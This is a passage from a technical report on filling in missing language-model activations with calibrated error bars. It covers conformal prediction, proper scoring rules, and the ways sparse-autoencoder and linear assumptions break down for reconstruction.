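*Beyond Accuracy* found this mismatch after hiding 30% of the values in five complete tables of numbers. With values hidden at random, SoftImpute, a low-rank method related to SiLRTC and HaLRTC, had a smaller average error than MICE on four of the five tables. MICE, which predicts each column from the others by regression and adds random scatter, had the best calibration overall, and SoftImpute had the worst. The study estimated uncertainty from the spread of results across repeated runs. SoftImpute gives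 almost the same result every time, so its estimated uncertainty is small even when its error is large.

Raj and Esha report a similar result for the dead cells of a particle detector. DDRM, another diffusion method, was about as accurate as the other methods, but its intervals were too narrow. DDNM and RePaint had much better coverage.

Calibration also depends on how much we observe. *Uncertainty Aware AFM-IR Hyperspectral Cube Reconstruction via Convolutional-Attentive Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) reconstructs chemical maps from a few infrared measurements. With 0.1% of the values observed, intervals meant to contain 95.4% of the unobserved values contained 40% to 50% of them. Recalibration raised this to about 99%, so the intervals were now too wide. With 1% observed, the recalibrated intervals contained about 95%. A test for an activation log should therefore hide as many coordinates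 as the log is missing.

### What the measurement leaves open and what the model gets wrong

If the density p(x) is correct, the posterior accounts for all the uncertainty that remains after the measurement, and its intervals have the right coverage. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) uses this to test approximate posteriors. If the data come from the model itself, wrong coverage must be due to the approximation.

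We could test a density model of activations in the same two stages. We first generate vectors from the fitted density, hide some coordinates, and count how often the predicted intervals contain the hidden values. If this coverage is wrong, the error is in how we compute the conditional distribution. We then repeat the test on real activations. If the coverage is wrong only there, the error is in the fitted density. For the GLP, the diffusion model of activations, this would separate errors in the inpainting method from errors in the learned density.

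A posterior can include some model error if it treats the model's parameters as uncertain. In the earlier example with 2,000 observed neurons and 4,000 reference vectors, the covariance formula gave an error variance of 0.18, but the true variance was 0.72. The formula's 95% intervals would therefore contain only about 67% of the true values. A Bayesian regression would give wider intervals because it also includes uncertainty about the weights.

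It would not correct a wrong assumption. In the earlier example with code and prose, a regression that assumes one error variance for all texts would converge to a variance of 0.36 even with unlimited data. Its 95% intervals would contain nearly all the true values for code and 84% of those for prose.

Model error can also widen the spread of generated samples. In *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied flow models that receive a known input and generate the unknown value. When they trained a model too briefly to learn the fine oscillations of a curve, its samples spread across the range of those oscillations. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the average variance of the samples is at least the true variance plus the squared error of the mean. For example, if the true variance is 0.04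 and the mean is typically off by 0.3, the average variance of the samples is at least 0.13.

This extra spread helps coverage. In tests in several fields, including robot control and cell biology, coverage on new data stayed near or above the stated level until the models began to overfit, and then fell. Coverage on the training data stayed high even then, so a coverage test needs held-out data. The samples alone don't show whether their spread comes from the measurement or the model, so we can't use them to decide whether to log more coordinates or train for longer.

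Sharma and colleagues give no formal coverage guarantee. Ye and Chen prove that coverage approaches the stated level as the amount of training data grows, but only for data from a Gaussian process with gaps placed completely at random. Both studies concern models trained with the known values as input, and the GLP was not trained that way.

### Uncertainty that grows away from the training data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It usually assumes that a function has similar values at nearby inputs, so its uncertainty is small near known points and grows with distance from them. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, apply this to neurons. Their method, GAPA, stores the totals z that a layer's neurons compute on training data, before the activation function φ. For a new z, each neuron's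 variance is

k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where k(z, z′) = c² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²) measures how similar two vectors are. The vector k contains the similarities between z and the stored vectors, K those among the stored vectors, and σ² is a small constant for numerical stability. With a single stored vector at distance r and σ² = 0, the variance is c²(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)). It is 0 at the stored vector, 0.63c² at distance ℓ and 0.98c² at distance 2ℓ.

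GAPA applies to observed activations. It leaves the computed value φ(z) unchanged and attaches a variance that expresses how unfamiliar the input is, then carries that variance forward to the network's output. When Bergna and colleagues tested these outputs on three regression datasets, GAPA's predictive distributions gave the true answers a higher likelihood than those of all the competing methods. In Llama 3.2 3B, GAPA's uncertainty helped distinguish the text collection used to build the store from another collection.

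These tests can't show whether an activation's variance is the right size, because there is no activation error to compare it with. GAPA sets c from the standard deviation of each neuron's totals.

For missing activations, we could instead fit a Gaussian process to a reconstruction's errors as a function of the observed coordinates x_O. Held-out errors would then determine c, and the error bar would widen for unfamiliar readings. GAPA treats neurons as independent, so this version would also need to model correlated errors.

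### Intervals for a whole vector

Suppose 100 coordinates are missing and we give a calibrated 90% interval for each. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 intervals contain their true values is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If the errors always rise and fall together, that probability is 0.9. Measuring coverage separately for each coordinate gives 90% in both cases.

To cover the whole vector, we need a joint region. The simplest is a box made of 99.9% intervals, one for each of the 100 coordinates. Each interval has at most a 0.1% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that any of them misses is at most 10%. The box therefore contains the true vector at least 90% of the time, however the errors are correlated. For Gaussian errors, its sides are twice as long as the separate 90% intervals.

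An ellipsoid can take account of the correlations. It contains every x_M for which

(x_M − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x_M − m) ≤ r²

where m and V are the estimated mean and covariance. For 100 Gaussian coordinates and a 90% target, r² is about 118.5. Ye and Chen use a ball around the mean instead, which treats all directions alike. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 99 have 0.1, the ball needs a radius of about 16.5, which says almost nothing about those 99.

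### Scoring the whole distribution

A proper scoring rule compares a stated distribution with the true value, and its expected value is best when the stated distribution is the correct one. It therefore rewards both calibration and sharpness. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this for a single coordinate:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the true value, X and X′ are independent draws from the stated distribution, and a lower CRPS is better. If the stated distribution is a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

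In the earlier example with two equally likely atoms, the missing value is 2 or −2. The average scores are:

| Stated distribution | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| 2 or −2, with 50% each | 1.00 |
| Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 | 1.20 |
| 0 with certainty | 2.00 |
| 2 with certainty | 2.00 |

The energy score extends the CRPS to vectors by replacing absolute values with distances. Suppose two missing coordinates are either both 2 or both −2, with equal probability. A forecast that assigns probability one half to each pair scores 1.41. If the forecast instead treats the coordinates as independent, it scores worse, at 1.71, even though its forecast for each coordinate is still perfectly calibrated and has the same CRPS.

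*Inferring Neural Activity Changes under Recording Uncertainty with Transformers and Variational Inference* (2026) reports the energy score together with the coverage of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. It first rescales every coordinate to a comparable spread. Activations need the same rescaling, since a few huge coordinates would otherwise determine the score. We need the coverage figures too, because an energy score of 1.41 alone doesn't show whether the 90% intervals are right.

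### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the predictive model and only minimal ones about the data. We could therefore apply it to any reconstruction method in this report, including those that give no error bars. For a single missing coordinate, the split version works as follows:

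1. Fit the reconstruction method on one set of complete activations.
2. Take 999 other complete activations, the calibration cases, and hide the same coordinate in each.
3. Reconstruct the hidden values and record the absolute errors.
4. Sort the errors. For a 90% target, the 900th smallest is the radius r.
5. For a new activation, state the estimate ± r.

If the 999 calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. So it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. In general, the radius is the calibration error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up and counting from the smallest, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the permitted failure rate.

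For a whole vector, we need one score per case. We could divide each coordinate's error by the typical error for that coordinate and use the largest ratio as the score. If the 900th smallest score is r, we give each coordinate an interval of ± r times its typical error. All the intervals then contain the true values simultaneously with probability at least 90%, even if the errors in different coordinates are correlated.

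We can also divide each error by the method's estimated standard deviation for that input. The guarantee still holds, and the intervals are wider for inputs where this estimate is larger.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Under exchangeability, the interval is guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 90%. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) points out that this probability is taken over both the calibration cases and the new one. For a particular set of 999 calibration cases, coverage on new inputs will usually be between 88% and 92%.

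The method doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for each input. In the example with code and prose, a single radius could reach 90% overall by containing nearly every value for code and 80% for prose. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, for a continuous distribution, no method can guarantee useful coverage at every input without further assumptions. If we can tell code from prose, we can aim for the more modest goal of the right coverage within each group by calibrating the two separately.

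Average coverage can also hide large differences between outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics* (2025) found that, in some tests of a simplified cloud model, the coverage of conformal intervals had a standard deviation of over 12 percentage points across variables and times.

The guarantee also no longer applies when the data change. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and we calibrate 90% intervals on English web pages. If the errors are twice as large on the legal documents in the log, the intervals for those documents contain only about 59% of the true values.

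### Holding out whole documents

Tokens from the same document share a topic, a language and often whole phrases, so they are not exchangeable with tokens from another document. If our 999 calibration tokens come from ten documents, and the errors depend mainly on the document, we have little more evidence than ten cases would give.

The documents used for calibration must be separate from those used to fit the method. The simplest design takes one random token from each of 999 documents, and the coverage guarantee then applies to a random token from a new document. Luo and colleagues also took one token per document when they compared generated activations with real ones, though they were not testing coverage.

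We could use the largest error in each document as its score, to cover every missing value in the document at once. A 90% target then requires at least nine calibration documents. With exactly nine, the radius is the largest score.

### Coverage for different patterns of gaps

If a log always omits the same neurons, the calibration cases can have the same gaps. When the gaps vary, coverage can depend on which neurons are missing. In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved that, for predictions made from incomplete inputs, coverage holds on average for any cause of missingness and almost any way of filling the gaps. They also found that the intervals tend to be too narrow for some patterns of missing inputs.

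If the calibration vectors are complete, we can hide the same coordinates in them that are missing from the new vector. This restores the guarantee for that pattern of missing coordinates, provided the gaps are unrelated to the activations. But if the activations determine which coordinates are missing, a vector that was already missing those coordinates differs from one in which we hid them.

Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, handle this by weighting the calibration cases differently. They aim for valid coverage under each pattern of missing values, whatever the cause of the gaps. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) proves the weaker property that coverage is right on average over all cases in which a given coordinate is missing. Its theorem requires every possible pattern to have some chance of occurring, but some patterns can't occur in a log that always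 keeps exactly 128 values.

All three methods predict a separate outcome from inputs with missing values, and they need the true outcome for every calibration case. To use them here, we would treat the missing activation as the outcome, so we would still need calibration cases where we know its value.

### A log that kept only large activations

A log that kept only large activations has no true values for checking reconstructions of the small ones. We could hide some of the saved values and test the reconstruction on those, but the result can be badly misleading because the saved values are all large.

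Suppose a neuron's activations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the log saves only values beyond ±1. We can infer the neuron's sign from the other neurons, but nothing about its size. A method that learns from the saved values will estimate their average size, about 1.5 or −1.5. If we also calibrate on saved values, the interval needs a radius of about 0.6 to cover 90% of them, so for a positive value it runs from 0.9 to 2.1. A coverage test on the log alone would therefore give 90%, but the interval contains only about 7% of the unsaved positive values, which all lie below 1.

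The guarantee fails because logging selected the calibration cases by their values. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns of the same problem in text classification, where keeping only the calibration cases that the model classified correctly would break exchangeability.

We can fix this by getting complete activations from similar texts, applying the log's rule to them, and both fitting and calibrating on the values it drops. In our example, the estimate for a positive value becomes 0.46 and the 90% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.90. This works only if we can still run the model or saved some complete vectors earlier. Otherwise the intervals depend on an assumed density for the small activations, and we can't use the log to test that assumption.

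*Beyond Accuracy* started from complete tables, so it could measure the effect of such gaps. With a few exceptions, calibration was best when the gaps were completely random, worse when they depended on other observed values, and worst when they depended on the missing values themselves.

### The closest published tests on language models

Luo and colleagues checked the GLP's samples by computing the Fréchet distance and by plotting the samples along the two directions in which activations vary most. They also measured how much the loss increased when they replaced the real activations with denoised ones. None of these checks compares the spread of the samples with the errors on hidden coordinates.

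*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) tests coverage, but for a model's outputs. It trains a small network to predict the range of a language model's numerical answers from its hidden states, which are observed rather than reconstructed. The network's 50%, 90% and 95% intervals contained close to those percentages of the model's actual answers.

Models that skip layers to save time have missing hidden states. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) fills them by copying the last computed state. *Fast yet Safe* (2024) uses statistical guarantees, related to conformal prediction, to decide when a model may stop early. These guarantees limit the loss of output quality, but the copied states may still be far from the true ones.

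Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, come closest to a guarantee for reconstructed activations. They replace one layer of a language model with its SAE reconstruction, computed from the complete activation, and derive an upper bound on the original model's average prediction loss. The bound adds up

- the loss with reconstructed activations, using only atoms that appeared in a calibration set
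- the average difference in loss between the original activations and the full SAE reconstruction
- a penalty for new texts that need other atoms
- a margin for chance, which shrinks as the number of test sequences grows

The test sequences must be independent draws from the same source. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the bound was lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability. The bound limits an average loss and gives no interval for any activation.

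## Where the sparse and linear assumptions fail

Reconstruction with a sparse dictionary relies on several assumptions about activations, none of which holds exactly in trained networks. The studies in this section all measured complete activations, so any conclusions about missing activations are inferences that nobody seems to have tested.

### Errors that aren't random noise

In the dictionary model, an activation is x = Dz + e, where z has few non-zero weights and e is small random noise. If that were right, we could not predict the size of an activation's error from the activation at all.

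*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) used linear regression to predict the error of each of 329 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for three language models from the complete activation. Except in the first and last few layers, the regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. This is evidence that the error is not independent noise, because the length of such noise would be unpredictable. The regression also explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector itself, but this is weaker evidence because the activation includes the error. If the error were independent noise that made up 20% of the activation's variance in every direction, the regression would still explain 20% of the error's variance.

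The table splits the unexplained variance at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for SAEs with about 60 active atoms. The figures follow from the curves Engels and colleagues fitted, and the last column is an extrapolation.

| Source of the error | 16,000 atoms | 1 million atoms | Unlimited atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features not yet in the dictionary | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Other error that a linear map predicts | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
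| Error that the linear map doesn't predict | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total unexplained | 31.1% | 21.9% | 18.6% |

Adding atoms to the dictionary reduces only the error in the first row, although in some other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat. Large and small SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens.

A better search for the code reduces the error slightly. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of OMP, using the same number of active atoms. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Extrapolated to unlimited atoms, the total falls from 18.6% to 13.6%, while the nonlinear part falls only from 12.2% to 11.7%.

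Their explanation is that activations have a dense component, spread over too many directions for a sparse code to represent, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. To check whether the regression can separate these two sources of error, they built artificial activations from known atoms and added noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. The estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. If the explanation also holds for real activations, a different model of the same activations might avoid much of the nonlinear error.

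Treating structured errors as independent noise makes intervals too narrow. Suppose an atom has an entry of 1 at each of 100 observed coordinates and at one missing coordinate, so any error in the atom's estimated weight adds an equal error to the reconstructed value at the missing coordinate. The dictionary's error has variance 1 at each observed coordinate, of which 0.09 comes from a dense component that shifts all 100 up or down together. If we treat the errors as independent, we calculate a standard deviation of 0.1 for the weight. The true standard deviation is 0.31, because the shared shift doesn't average out. A 95% interval based on the calculated standard deviation therefore contains the true weight only 47% of the time. With 400 observed coordinates, the calculated standard deviation falls to 0.05 but the true one falls only to 0.30, so coverage drops to 25%.

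The best remedy is to model the errors as well. We can estimate their full covariance matrix R from complete held-out activations, and then use the errors at the observed coordinates to predict those at the missing ones:

estimate of x_M = D_M z + R_MO R_OO⁻¹ (x_O − D_O z)

This applies the Gaussian formula to the dictionary's residual. In the example, it can't improve the estimate, because the shift is indistinguishable from the atom at the observed coordinates, but using R to compute the weight's uncertainty would widen the interval to the right size. We could also let the size of R depend on the input, since the error's length is predictable. The study's regressions used complete activations, so predictions from the observed coordinates alone would be less accurate.

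### Atoms that depend on each other

Independent switches in the prior and separate penalties on each weight both treat one atom's activity as unrelated to another's. But features often form hierarchies, and training for sparsity then creates dependence between atoms. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example that every text about India is also about Asia, so a straightforward code would use two atoms for such a text. An SAE can use just one through feature absorption, in which it learns an atom for India that includes the Asia direction and an atom for Asia that stays off when the text is about India.

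*A is for Absorption* (2024) produced feature absorption in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) using synthetic features, including a specific feature that was active only when a more general one was. The SAE's atom for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was active, and the atom for the specific feature included the general feature's direction. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

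Absorption barely affects the reconstruction of a complete vector, but it can make a filled-in value wrong. Suppose the India direction affects only an observed coordinate and the Asia direction only a missing one. In texts about India, both have an average weight of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two weights are unrelated. The combined atom is (1, 1), so when the observed coordinate is 3, the model fills in 3 for the missing one. The correct estimate is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the combined atom fixes the ratio between the two weights, the model's estimated standard deviation is also wrong, at close to zero.

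Errors in the prior can make the error bar too wide or too narrow. Suppose the Asia atom is active in 10% of all texts and adds 2 to the missing coordinate when active. Independent switches then add a variance of 0.36 to that coordinate even in a text about India, where this atom is always off, so the error bar is too wide. If instead two atoms are each active 10% of the time, always together, and each adds 1 to the missing coordinate, independent switches give a variance of 0.18 before we take the reading into account. The true value is 0.36, so the error bar is too narrow.

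An SAE with too few atoms may merge features. In an experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025), a single atom had to represent a general feature and a specific one that accompanied it 20% of the time. The atom's direction became a mixture of the two, so it would add some of the specific feature to the missing coordinates even when that feature was absent. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method can separate them by reconstruction alone. That only matters for filling gaps if the log contains texts where one feature occurs without the other.

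Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, try to break up such combinations during training. They replace a random 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. The masking hides tokens from the language model, not coordinates from the SAE. The table shows their absorption scores, where 100 means no absorption.

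| Active atoms | Pythia-160M, normal | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma-2-2B, normal | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helps most when few atoms are active. On Gemma, it makes the score slightly worse with 80 or 160 active atoms. Allowing more active atoms has a larger effect than masking. On Pythia with 20 active atoms, masking also lowers the share of variance explained from 72.2% to 71.3%, a small change but in the wrong direction for filling gaps.

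These scores measure how well atoms detect the first letter of a word, so they are weak evidence about missing activations. They may also be unreliable. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the test suite these scores come from, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of its metrics failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. The others varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed, so an improvement of two points may mean little.

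For reconstruction, the more direct reply is to put the dependence into the prior. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to the on/off states of SAE atoms:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

Here s_i is 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't, and the first sum runs over all pairs. h_i reflects how often atom i is active, and J_ij is positive for atoms that tend to be active together and negative for atoms that exclude each other. For example, with h_i = −1.5 and a single partner with J = 1, atom i is active 0.7% of the time when its partner is inactive and 27% when its partner is active.

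Bhalla and colleagues use the model to find groups of related atoms. It could also replace the independent switches in a spike-and-slab prior, because Gibbs sampling needs only the probability of one switch given the others. But with 4,096 atoms there are about 8.4 million pairs to estimate, and pairs can still miss interactions among three or more atoms.

### Variation spread over many directions

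Sparse codes also assume that only a few directions matter for any one activation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyze what happens when this is false. They model the activation of a language model that is reasoning step by step as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g stands for everything that varies between reasoning texts, such as the wording and the order of steps. It is a Gaussian vector spread evenly over n other directions, with a total variance of 1.

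They then find the code z that minimizes ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where W contains all n + 1 directions exactly. Since these directions are perpendicular, the solution moves each weight toward zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue's weight falls from 1 to 0.8, whatever n is. But the other weights have a standard deviation of 1/√n, which for n = 100 is only half of the 0.2 by which the penalty reduces them, so most of them become zero. On average, the code keeps 15% of the squared length of g for n = 25, 1.2% for n = 100 and almost nothing for n = 400. The theorem says that the share is at most

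√(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

which falls exponentially as n grows.

The loss occurs even with a perfect dictionary and a complete activation. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK codes, using a model they describe as intentionally simplified and useful as motivation.

Their experiments test whether atoms respond to cues, as the theory predicts. They selected atoms that were much more active on reasoning texts than on other texts, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each atom into texts without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the selected atoms. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't measure how much of the other variation the reconstructions lose.

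When such an activation has missing coordinates, the sparse method would fill in the part that belongs to the cue and leave out most of the rest, so all reasoning texts with the same cue would get similar estimates. An error bar that covers only the uncertainty about the active atoms will be much too small, because it omits the variation lost this way.

The Gaussian estimate has an advantage here because it can add up weak evidence from many directions without setting any of them to zero. The correction with R described above combines the two methods, using the dictionary for the few strong directions and the Gaussian formula for the many weak ones.

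### Features that need several dimensions

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

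Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, with the cosine and sine of an angle as coordinates. If we observe a cosine of 0.62 but the sine is missing, two days fit, with sines of 0.78 and −0.78. Over the whole week the cosine and sine are uncorrelated, so the Gaussian estimate of the sine is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71, whatever the cosine is. A dictionary with one atom per day does better, provided we keep both candidates instead of averaging them to (0.62, 0), which doesn't correspond to any day.

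*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B represents uncertainty between two days, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became more balanced, the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved toward the center of the circle, so the average, which lies between the two days, does not seem to represent this uncertainty. Activations for evenly balanced sentences were 21% to 27% closer to the center than those for sentences that named one day with certainty.

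Activations from ordinary text also left gaps between the days. Gupta and colleagues analyzed 32,799 excerpts from web pages that ended in the name of a day. After they removed the shift caused by each excerpt's earlier words, the activations formed seven clusters. Activations within a cluster typically scattered by 0.23 of the circle's radius, while neighboring days were about 0.9 of the radius apart. An estimate halfway between two days is therefore an activation that the network rarely produces, even for ambiguous sentences. Because days are discrete, the result may not carry over to continuous features such as color.

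Learned dictionaries also represent curved features inefficiently. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined features such as years, colors and temperatures. The SAEs represented such a feature with many partly redundant atoms, each active on a limited part of the curve, rather than with the ideal small, fixed group of atoms that spans the few dimensions the feature occupies. Among the atoms for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

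Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with a low reconstruction error must still preserve the shape of the curve, however many atoms it uses. That argument works for complete vectors, but when coordinates are missing, we may be unable to tell which part of the curve an activation lies on. Confusing neighboring atoms causes little error if they have similar values in the missing coordinates, but Bhalla and colleagues warn that neighboring atoms need not point in similar directions. Confusing distant parts of the curve, as with the two days above, can produce a large error.

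A dictionary's individual atoms may also differ between training runs. In synthetic tests, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features sharing a small number of dimensions were much less stable as individual atoms than other features, but the space they spanned together was more reproducible than chance. Filling gaps depends more on that space than on the particular atoms, so this instability is less of a problem for reconstruction than for interpretation. To measure its effect on reconstruction, we could train several dictionaries from different random starts, fill the same gap with each, and include the variance between their estimates in the error bar.

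### A few enormous activations

So far we have treated all coordinates alike. Real residual streams contain massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early layers produce them, and they cause later layers to attend to those tokens, often regardless of the input. Because of them, a single direction can hold nearly all of the variance, as in the models that Delisle and Tan studied.

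Squared error gives massive activations a large influence. An estimate of 990 for a true value of 1,000 is 1% off, yet it contributes as much squared error as 100 ordinary coordinates that are each off by 1. If we choose λ or the number of active atoms by squared error, we mostly choose what works for massive activations.

Rare, very large activations can ruin a covariance estimate. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1 on ordinary tokens, with a correlation of 0.8, but on one token in 1,000 the first is 1,000 and the second is 10. Including those tokens raises the first coordinate's variance from 1 to about 1,000 and lowers the weight for predicting the second from the first from 0.8 to about 0.01. For an ordinary token where the first coordinate is 2, we would then estimate the second as 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.99, when the correct estimate is 1.6 with a standard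 deviation of 0.6.

Sparse codes have a different problem on tokens with massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that, in three of their models, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active atoms for the dominant direction on these tokens. These atoms point only partly along that direction, and their other components cancel out. When coordinates are missing, the fit enforces this cancellation only at the observed ones. A slightly different set of weights could fit the observed coordinates equally well but produce large errors at the missing ones.

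Delisle and Tan's remedy, which removes the dominant direction before encoding, reduced the SAEs' error in the remaining directions by 0.8% to 33.9%. It requires the activation's exact component along that direction, which we can't compute from an incomplete vector. If we plan ahead, we can save that component as one extra number per token. Otherwise, we can add the direction to the dictionary as a column without a penalty, as with the all-ones vector earlier, and estimate its weight from the observed coordinates.

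Another option is to handle the unusual tokens separately. Delisle and Tan found that published SAEs for Qwen models had 92 to 220 times as much error outside the dominant direction as reported, with both errors measured as shares of the variance. Dropping the longest 0.8% or so of activation vectors reduced this factor to about 1.03. A log of the largest values would reveal these tokens immediately, as would a log of random weighted sums, because massive activations make the sums unusually large.

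The problem of one direction dominating the variance differs by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, a single direction held 93% to 94% of the variance in an early and a middle layer but only 11% in the last, so it is worth checking each layer before choosing a method.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A dictionary learned from one kind of text may describe another badly. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *At the Edge of Understanding* on a model whose training data they knew exactly. They trained a small GPT-2 on simple stories without typos, trained SAEs on its activations, and then added typos to new stories. With a typo in every word, the layer 6 SAE used nearly 30% more atoms over the course of a story, and its reconstruction error tended to rise.

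They combine the two signs of unfamiliarity in an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and p_i is the fraction of that data in which atom i was active. The second term is large when rare atoms are active. An atom with a weight of 1 adds 4.6 if it was active in 1% of the training data, but only 1.4 if it was active in 20%.

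With typos in half of the words, the average score rose only 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. That is enough to clearly distinguish collections of text, but with typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training data, so a single mildly unusual text could easily go unnoticed.

Small changes to the input can affect even a large model. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in a set of exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more atoms became active in an SAE at layer 19.

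Unfamiliar inputs make both the reconstructed activations and their error bars less accurate. A fixed number of active atoms may be too small for these inputs, and the prior favors common atoms even when rare ones are correct. The errors we measured on familiar texts also underestimate the errors on unfamiliar ones, so intervals based on them are too narrow, as with the legal documents in the previous section.

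An energy score could serve as a warning, but we would have to compute it from the observed coordinates. When we observe few coordinates, some code nearly always fits them well, so the first term becomes much less informative. The second term remains informative if the solver finds roughly the right atoms. Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, because a TopK code always has the same number of active atoms. They note that many kinds of unfamiliar input remain untested.

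If the score is high, we can widen the interval or decline to give an estimate. If we have some complete activations from the new kind of text, it is better to retrain the dictionary and measure its errors again. Training on masked text may also help. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that it improved classifiers based on SAE codes by 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points on unfamiliar datasets, though classifiers using the raw activations were still better.

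### Which failures a density model avoids

The mixture of factor analyzers and the GLP (the diffusion model of activations) don't use a sparse code. Both can learn from the data which features occur together and can represent the seven days of the week as separate clusters. When the observed coordinates fit two of the days, they can return both as candidates without a special prior.

The mixture still assumes, though in a milder form, that each region has only about ten factors and that the remaining noise is independent. It therefore treats most variation spread over 100 directions as independent noise. The GLP makes neither assumption.

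The mixture handles massive activations more easily because it can give the affected tokens their own component, which keeps them from distorting the covariances of the other components. The GLP may have more trouble because its preprocessing divides each coordinate by its overall standard deviation, which is about 32 for the first coordinate in the example above. This shrinks the coordinate's ordinary variation from 1 to 0.03, so noise hides it until almost the last denoising step. Errors in such small differences also add little to the squared-error loss, so training does little to correct them.

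Both models have trouble with unfamiliar inputs, because each has learned only how activations are distributed on its training texts. With the mixture, we can detect an unusual reading from its density p(x_O). The GLP doesn't directly give this density, so it would need a separate way to detect unusual readings.

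## Whether a reconstruction works inside the network

Squared error weights all directions equally, but later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. A reconstruction can therefore be very close to the real activation and still change the network's output, or be far off and leave the output unchanged. If we want to continue the network's computation from a reconstruction, or draw conclusions about that computation, we have to test its effect on the network as well as its accuracy.

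Apart from the packet-loss experiments with image classifiers, the studies in this section replaced activations whose true values were available.

### The substitution test

The substitution test measures this effect on complete activations:

1. Run the network on a text and save the activation x at one layer.
2. Hide the coordinates that are missing from the log, and reconstruct them.
3. Run the network again, put the reconstruction in place of x, and let the remaining layers run.
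4. Compare the new output with the original one.

One way to compare outputs is the loss increase. Another is the divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

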